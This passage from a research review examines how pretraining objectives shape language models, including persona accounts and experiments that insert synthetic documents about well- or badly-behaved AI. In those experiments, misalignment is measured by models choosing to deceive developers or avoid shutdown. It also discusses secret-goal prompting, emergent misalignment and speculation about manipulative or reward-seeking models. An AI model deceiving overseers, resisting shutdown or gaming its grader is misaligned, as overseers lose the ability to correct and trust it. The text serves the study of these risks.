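A model that predicts text written by many people has to predict how each of them will continue. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) proposed thinking of GPT models as simulators. On this view, a model has no overall goal of its own, but with the right prompt it can produce the words of someone who has one. The same model can continue a general's orders and a pacifist's letter, so neither writer's aims are a disposition of the model.

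Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extended this idea to finished assistants. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. If so, training a model to give a certain answer also teaches it what sort of character would give that answer. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code that users didn't request sometimes express a wish to harm people, since someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code.

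They also point to behaviour that post-training probably didn't reward. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about concealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The idea must have come from text, but because the prompt strongly suggested a secret goal, the example shows only that the model can produce this character, not that it is disposed to act like it.

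Work on activations has the same limitation. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had models write as, for example, an evil character and a harmless one, then subtracted the average activations for the harmless character from those for the evil one. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations makes its text more evil. They found such directions after only 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and directions from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. So post-training seems to reuse what pretraining built. But a model that can represent an evil character when researchers alter its activations does not necessarily behave like one without that intervention.

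Marks and colleagues describe a test that compares behaviour before and after post-training. The user's message says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, such as a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The preference for the harmless task therefore comes from post-training. It also affected text the model wrote in the user's voice, which is hard to explain if the model's preferences belong only to the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers, and think it could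 become less accurate as developers do more post-training.

### Pretraining on text about AI

If assistants draw on characters in their training text, stories about treacherous AI might help make AI treacherous. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four models that differed only in their pretraining text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

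The test consisted of 4,174 questions that told the model it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The team had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these questions and held out the rest. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action:

| Pretraining text | Questions matched by the documents (%) | Held-out questions (%) |
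|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then received the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This meets the standard for attributing a tendency to pretraining. Because all the models had the same objective, it also suggests that the difference came from the text.

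The evidence that training on documents about bad AI makes a model behave worse is weaker. Adding these documents raised the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. However, when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, misaligned choices increased and the increases persisted after post-training.

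The test also has weaknesses. The team presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that chose at random would score 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% could reflect little more than random choice, whereas 9% shows a clear preference. Removing discussion of AI meant replacing more than 9% of the pretraining text, which may have changed the model in other ways. Cost limited the team to one training run per model, and a choice between two described actions is weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples dealt mostly with harmful user requests rather than the behaviour in the test. The documents about well-behaved AI also did not protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on harmful examples.

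Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried a more direct method, adding short reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each reflection, an AI assistant comments on the preceding text according to a written set of values. The reflections began with a marker that later also introduced the assistant's replies in conversation. They trained 3-billion-parameter models, some with reflections throughout pretraining and others with reflections only during mid-training. All the models had the same post-training, which taught them to answer in the voice of the reflections.

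The models trained on the reflections from the start followed the written values more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. On the dilemmas, their advantage over models trained on the reflections late was about 19 points, compared with about 4 in smaller models trained on a fifth as much text. Late training on the reflections was enough to make models resist jailbreaks. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character in the reflections, so post-training was still needed to connect the character learned in pretraining to the assistant.

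Tice and colleagues had found less need to start early. When they added documents about well-behaved AI during only the last 1% of base-model training, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. The two experiments used different documents, tests and post-training, and Tice and colleagues' documents closely matched the test questions behind these figures. A model may be able to learn how an AI should act in familiar situations from late training alone, but may need longer to learn to apply the same values to new ones. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

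Pretraining text can also affect how a model responds to later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) used an artificial world in which each task had an aligned and a misaligned version. The more misaligned examples the pretraining data contained, the more the effect of narrow misaligned training spread to other tasks. For the hardest task, the ratio of the effect on other tasks to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

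Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network to predict upcoming sound, and it also learned to identify speakers. An author's character affects upcoming words much as a voice affects upcoming sounds, so we should expect a language model to represent the author's character. But nobody used the speech encoders to produce speech, so pretext research doesn't predict which character a language model will act out when a user asks for help.

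### Steering future text

Pretraining does not directly reward a language model for steering a document towards text that is easy to predict, such as a long row of zeros, because under teacher forcing the document continues as written, whatever the model predicts. Overstating the probability of a word that tends to have easy continuations raises the loss on that word without making the following words easier to predict. Researchers call such an objective myopic because it ignores the effects of a prediction on what comes later. Pre-caching, in which the model prepares activations for later predictions, does not change this because it cannot alter the text being predicted.

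Byrnes (2019), in *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions*, worried about what would happen if a system's predictions did affect its later input. Suppose researchers ask it to name a promising material for solar cells and then train it on articles about whatever it names. If articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and those about hematite clear, the system might favour hematite because it rates the answer and articles together as more plausible. In a more alarming version, the system outputs a plea for help from inside a computer because it predicts that people will respond by feeding it zeros.

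The commenter interstice replied that a consistent forecaster would not make the first mistake. If it expects an article about pyrite after the answer "pyrite", the probabilities of all possible articles add up to 1, however confusing each one is. Choosing the most probable sequence could favour hematite, but drawing each word from the predicted probabilities would not. Interstice also argued that gradient descent would discourage the plea for help, because it adjusts the model towards the text that occurs, and the plea is a bad prediction of that text.

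Byrnes accepted that training does not reward manipulation itself, but thought it could arise as a side effect of useful habits. To predict the next word, a system has to infer what kind of document it is in, which involves expectations about much later text. Suppose it assigns a high probability to one event and a low probability to another, then gets evidence that the first causes the second. It should raise its estimate of the second. If it mistakenly lowers its estimate of the first instead, the expected consequences of a prediction will have influenced the prediction. Another commenter doubted that a system trained only to predict the next token from earlier ones would gain anything by looking ahead like this. Byrnes suggested testing transformers for the effect but did not know what the test would show, so the worry rests on an argument about how a system might reason, without evidence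 from base models.

A forecast can also come true because people act on it, even if the system isn't trying to steer the outcome. Suppose many people act on a system's forecast of a bank run. If it forecasts a 5% chance, people stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it forecasts 70%, enough people withdraw their money to make the chance 70%. A system retrained on the outcomes could settle on either forecast, because both are accurate. The 5% forecast has a lower expected loss, 0.20 compared with 0.61, so a system that chose forecasts for their consequences would choose that one. But as interstice pointed out, ordinary training doesn't select for this and stays with whichever self-consistent forecast it reaches first. Language models may be part of a slow loop like this, since text about earlier chatbots becomes training data for later ones, as Marks and colleagues note.

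Pretext researchers did not study steering, but joint embedding is a close parallel. There, a network helps produce its own targets and can make them trivial unless its designers prevent it. A next-token model cannot simplify its targets this way, because people wrote them before training began. The parallel supports the argument from teacher forcing, but it doesn't show what a model will do once its own output starts to determine its training signal.

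Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the text it produces, so the model could gain from seeking reward for its own sake, for example by writing what its grader prefers instead of what its users want. Suppose researchers tested copies of one model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, and the later copies sided with the grader more often. Pretraining could not account for the increase, because all the copies would have had the same pretraining.

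## Does changing the objective change what is learned?

The fifth expectation was that changing the targets or the inputs would remove shortcuts that more data leaves in place. Researchers can test this directly by training models on the same text, with architectures as similar as possible, and changing only what the models predict. Most of these experiments measure benchmark scores, which can rise for reasons other than better features, so the most useful ones also examine the trained network.

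### Hiding the path so far

The star-graph task is a useful first case because its easy cue is known. The network can find the next node by looking up the edge that leaves the previous one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) removes this cue with teacherless training, which replaces the true path in the network's input with identical dummy tokens. If the path is 50, 37, 9, 72, 28, the network must predict 72 as the fourth node from only the list of edges, the start and the goal, without being given the 9 that comes before it.

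In most cases the networks then failed to fit even their training graphs. On some of the easier star graphs, they did fit the training graphs and also solved new ones. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, as we would expect if it was working backwards from the goal. So removing the cue let networks learn the harder pattern, but only where the task was still easy enough to learn without it. Jigsaw networks also learned less when their puzzles became too hard.

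### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction is a smaller change. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues attached several prediction heads to one shared network. At each position, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. The loss adds up the errors of all the heads, but generating text requires only the first head. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed one layer from the shared network for every head it added.

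On the star graph, the second head has to predict 9 from the start node without being given 37, so it can't look up the edge from 37. But 9 is two steps back from the goal, while 37 is three. The extra head therefore trains the network on an easier version of the problem it has to solve to predict 37. Frydenlund had argued that the original task lacked such easier versions.

Huang and colleagues analysed how this works in a simplified two-layer network on stars with two arms and three nodes. With two-token prediction, the first layer learns to attend to the goal and the second layer finds the node that leads to it. The head that predicts the second token gives the first layer its own training signal. Ordinary training mixes the signals for the two layers, and the network doesn't learn this procedure. They saw similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on stars with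 five arms.

Multi-token prediction has benefits beyond blocking the edge lookup. The lookup is useless on trees that branch at every node, yet multi-token prediction still did better than next-token prediction there in most settings, especially with little data or a small model. It also helped with two other problems where the model must find a full solution before writing the first token. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9% when it predicted seven tokens at once. In 3-SAT, where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

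Results on ordinary text and code are more mixed. The table shows how many programming problems the 7-billion-parameter models of Gloeckle and colleagues solved at the first attempt, on three benchmarks:

| Training data | Predicted at once | MBPP (%) | HumanEval (%) | APPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 billion bytes | 1 byte | 19.3 | 18.1 | 0.1 |
| 313 billion bytes | 8 bytes | 32.3 | 21.8 | 1.2 |
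| 200 billion tokens | 1 token | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 200 billion tokens | 4 tokens | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 1 token | 40.7 | 31.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4 tokens | 43.1 | 31.6 | 4.3 |

Multi-token prediction helped most in models that read text one byte at a time, presumably because the next byte is often the next letter of a half-finished word. Models that read tokens gained less, and their gains shrank or disappeared with longer training. Small models did worse with multi-token prediction than with next-token prediction, but a model with 13 billion parameters solved 12% more HumanEval problems and 17% more MBPP problems.

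Predicting two tokens made no difference to scores on multiple-choice language tests, and predicting four lowered them slightly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model was ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but behind it after 500 billion. The most dependable gain was in speed, which is useful to developers but isn't evidence about the features a model learns. The extra heads can draft the next few tokens and the first head can check them all in one pass, which made a four-token model about three times as fast on code.

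Two other experiments are better evidence that the features changed. When the researchers removed the extra heads and fine-tuned the shared network on competition programming with ordinary next-token prediction, it did better than a network pretrained on the next token alone. They also trained small models on children's stories and tested them on stories whose characters had random two-token names. Once a name has appeared, a model can predict its second token by copying it from earlier in the story. Models with up to 30 million parameters copied far better after two-token training, but the advantage disappeared at 100 million.

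The difference between the objectives also mostly vanished when the team replaced 90% of the stories with books, because even the next-token models then learned to copy early in training. Changing the text thus had the same effect as changing the targets. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that induction heads depend on how much repetition the training text contains.

### Predicting the order of upcoming tokens

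*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* argues that predicting the exact token four places ahead is too hard to be a good training task. Its method, token order prediction, keeps the ordinary next-token loss and adds one output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary by how soon it will next appear. After "the" in "the cat sat down", "cat" should score highest, then "sat", then "down". The layer has to rank the tokens correctly but doesn't have to predict their exact positions. Developers discard the layer after training.

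The paper compared the methods on four kinds of star graph:

| Arms | Path length | Next token only (%) | Two tokens at once (%) | Four tokens at once (%) | Next token and order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 33.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | 32.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19.5 | 100 |

Predicting further ahead helped, which is what we would expect if the more distant targets supply the easier steps. A network that chose an arm at random and followed it would score 20%. Some networks scored 0.1% on the largest star, so they had not even learned to follow an arm.

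The same paper pretrained models on up to 104 billion tokens of educational web text. At 7 billion parameters, four-token prediction did worse than next-token prediction on seven of nine standard benchmarks, while token order prediction did better on seven. Its largest gain was on trivia questions, from 24.3% to 30.9%, and most of its other gains were about a point or less. After further training on mathematics and code, the token order model did better on GSM8K and MBPP but worse on HumanEval and a harder mathematics benchmark. It is less useful for drafting several tokens at once. None of these scores measures whether the model had stopped relying on a particular cue.

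### Predicting representations of text

I-JEPA predicts representations instead of missing pixels, and some researchers have tried predicting representations of text. *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the next-token loss and adds a second one. The last layer's vector at each position passes through a small extra network, and the output is trained to point in the same direction as the vector an early layer computes for the next token. The early layer is about a fifth of the way up the model, where "bank" already has different vectors in sentences about rivers and about loans. Training does not adjust the early layer to make its vectors easier to predict, because that would make them less useful as targets.

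At 3 billion parameters, the model trained this way and an ordinary one had the same next-token loss of 2.006 on held-out text. The researchers then froze both models and used the average of each model's last-layer vectors to classify texts, judge similarity and find duplicates. Over 25 tasks, the ordinary model scored 39.2 on average and the other model scored 41.6, doing better on 23 of them. This is direct evidence that changing the targets changes the features. It also supports the fourth expectation, that equal loss does not guarantee equally good features.

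The researchers checked what made the difference by averaging five other benchmarks:

| Added to the next-token loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.1 |
| A penalty for making tokens' vectors too similar | 20.8 |
| Predicting the early vector of the current token | 18.8 |
| Predicting the early vector of the next token | 23.6 |

The network easily learned to match the current token's vector almost perfectly, but its other abilities got worse. So an extra loss on the representation is not enough, and the target must be something the network has to work out.

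However, the test of frozen features covered only the last layer. Ordinary language models hold their most general features in the middle layers, so part of the new loss's effect may be to keep information in the last layer that an ordinary model still has in its middle layers. The loss seems to do more than that, since the average score of a model with 9 billion parameters on 13 benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 42.9. The method increased training computation by about 2%.

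LLM-JEPA uses joint embedding instead. It treats a description in words and the corresponding code as two views of the same thing and trains a model to predict the representation of one from the other (*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, 2025). It improved on ordinary fine-tuning in several tests, but it needs naturally paired data, which most text lacks. Pu, Fan and Lian add in *ER-JEPA* (2026) that aligning the two views well does not necessarily make a model's predictions accurate or stable.

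### Masked prediction in theory

Masked language models such as BERT tend to be better than next-token models at classifying text and worse at writing it. *Look Ahead or Look Around?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models of similar size. The masked model scored 80.5 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 72.8 for the next-token model. But it was worse at predicting running text, with a perplexity of 34.1 against 22.8 (lower is better).

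Their theory of the difference treats training as linking each context to each token the model has to predict from it. A linear classifier does well if contexts of the same class are well connected through shared targets. Masked prediction creates more connections because each context has many target positions, while in next-token prediction it has only one.

They calculated the effect for a toy language in which each class of text has its own set of words for each position. A number between 0 and 1 measures how far the network of links falls into separate pieces. It is 1 for next-token prediction, and for masked prediction it is

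√( s(1 − ρ) / (sρ(s − 1)) )

where s is the number of words in a text and ρ is the share of them that training hides. For texts of ten words with half of them hidden, this comes to one third. The number enters the bound on the classifier's error as a fourth power, so the term is 81 times smaller than for next-token prediction.

The toy language exaggerates the difference because each position has its own words, so contexts of different lengths never share a next token. In real text, the same word can follow a short or long context. Still, the theory suggests a remedy: have the model predict a token chosen at random from the next few. This objective, which is close to multi-token prediction, improved classification. The researchers attributed the weakness in writing to the fixed share of hidden text, since a model that writes has to continue contexts of any length, and they found that varying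 the length helped.

### Do masked and diffusion models escape the reversal curse?

Masked training eases the reversal curse only if it sometimes hides the name that the reverse question asks for. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested an existing way to get this effect in a left-to-right model, which places a partly masked copy of the sentence before the complete one and trains the model to predict the complete one token by token. The loss is still the next-token loss, but when the copy masks Daphne Barrington's name and leaves her film's title visible, the model predicts her name with the title already in its context.

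| Facts | Next-token training (%) | Next-token training after a masked copy (%) | BERT-style training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | near 0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Nonsense words | near 0 | 16.7 | 60.2 |
| Invented celebrities | near 0 | 45.0 | 86.4 |

The first row is the fairest comparison because its models were trained from scratch. In the other rows, the BERT-style results come from a much smaller and older pretrained model than the other results do, so the objective may not be why they are higher.

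Masking alone doesn't fully explain why the reversal curse lifts. Training on "[blank] is Knowledge" teaches a model to fill a blank to the left of "Knowledge", but a reversed question puts the blank on the right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* shows how the learning can transfer in a one-layer model. There, the support that a known word gives to a candidate for the blank is the stored association between the two words multiplied by the attention from the blank to the known word. In many current models, position affects only the attention. Training with the blank on the left therefore strengthens an association that the model can also use when the blank is on the right, provided the blank still attends to the known word. The paper proves that attention tends to be similar in the two arrangements, under assumptions about the model's vectors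 that may not hold in practice.

This is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a fact and its reverse have separate representations. The model may store one association from Daphne to her film and another from the film to Daphne. The second association works in either word order, but training has to create it.

Diffusion language models use masked prediction to generate text. They start with nothing but blanks and fill them in over several rounds. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, did about as well on 15 standard tasks as Llama 3, a next-token model of the same size. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters.

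*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA and tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o supplied the next line correctly 82.7% of the time and the previous line 34.3% of the time, while LLaDA scored 48.8% and 42.4%. The gap is smaller for LLaDA partly because it was much worse than GPT-4o at supplying the next line. The models also differed in size and training data, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments on invented facts. The reversal curse seems weaker in diffusion models but still present, and *DiffER* (2026) proposes a method for reducing it.

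### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning changes the objective more fundamentally, because it rewards a model for the text it generates instead of training it to match existing text. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied why reinforcement learning after pretraining can quickly improve abilities that pretraining leaves weak. They trained transformers to determine whether a row of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s (its parity). Some training examples gave only the answer, while others first included the running parity after each bit, which is much easier to learn than computing the answer in one step.

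With 50 bits and worked solutions in a quarter of the training examples, the network's accuracy was still at chance after about ten million examples of next-token training. Yet it had learned the long method, and used it in about a quarter of its sampled answers, matching the method's frequency in training. When the researchers instead always took the most probable token, the network gave a short answer and guessed.

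A short calculation explains this. Let p be the share of worked solutions. A worked solution always begins with the parity of the first bit, and a short answer happens to match that half the time. After this first token, a well-calibrated model continues with probability

2p / (1 + p)

When p is 0.25, this is 0.4, so stopping is more likely than continuing. The long method wins only if p is above one third, and accuracy in the experiments did jump at about that point.

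Now suppose the model is trained repeatedly on only its own correct answers. Worked solutions are always correct and guesses are correct half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a worked solution. Starting from 25%, the share rises to 40% after one round, which is enough. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this happens in a simplified linear model, and their transformers also went from guessing to perfect accuracy after very little reinforcement learning.

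The same method worked for multiplying five-digit numbers, where accuracy rose from about 0% to nearly 100%. It failed for seven-digit numbers when only a tenth of the examples showed the steps, because pretraining had not taught the network to carry them out and there was no successful method to reinforce. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the reasoning. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with the reasoning for every problem. Reinforcement learning soon raised accuracy to that model's level and then above it, with answers that no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The researchers suspect the model was by then drawing on its pretraining.

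In these experiments, next-token training failed to favour a good method because it reproduced how rarely people used that method. A strictly proper scoring rule rewards matching those frequencies. Rewarding correctness removes the reason to imitate the guesses, but it can't easily strengthen an association that the model never stored. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash still could not directly reverse facts after reinforcement learning.

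A weakness of next-token training alone therefore does not limit what a system can do if developers then train it with rewards. By late 2026, systems trained this way had proved major open theorems. The theory of Tsilivis and colleagues does not explain those proofs, because it assumes that the training text already contains correct solutions of the right kind, even if they are rare.

### More data or different targets?

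The evidence for the fifth expectation is strongest on artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues found that more graphs did not help next-token training on star graphs with two arms, whereas two-token training solved them with half a million graphs. Models also failed on reverse questions until training required them to predict the missing name from the rest of the fact. No model gave up a fully reliable cue just because it saw more text of the same kind, and none kept using a cue that a new objective had made useless. Either result would have refuted the expectation.

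New targets seem to work at least as much by providing easier steps towards a hard skill as by blocking a shortcut. The reasoning behind the expectation therefore needs correcting, because it treated the easy cue as the main obstacle, as colour histograms were for SimCLR. Teacherless training removed the cue and usually failed, Frydenlund's networks sometimes succeeded with the cue still available, and multi-token prediction also helped where there was no such cue. The parity experiments also make the distinction between data and targets less clear. With 11 or 12 bits instead of 50, networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction eventually learned to answer correctly, so in that case more data helped, but slowly.

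The expectation remains largely untested for ordinary text. Researchers have measured how new objectives change benchmark scores and, in one case, frozen features, but they have not identified a cue that a large language model relied on before the change and ignored afterwards. Most of the gains are a few points, while SimCLR lost 22 points when trained without colour distortion. We would expect this difference if no single cue in text can lower the next-token loss as much as a colour histogram can lower a contrastive loss.
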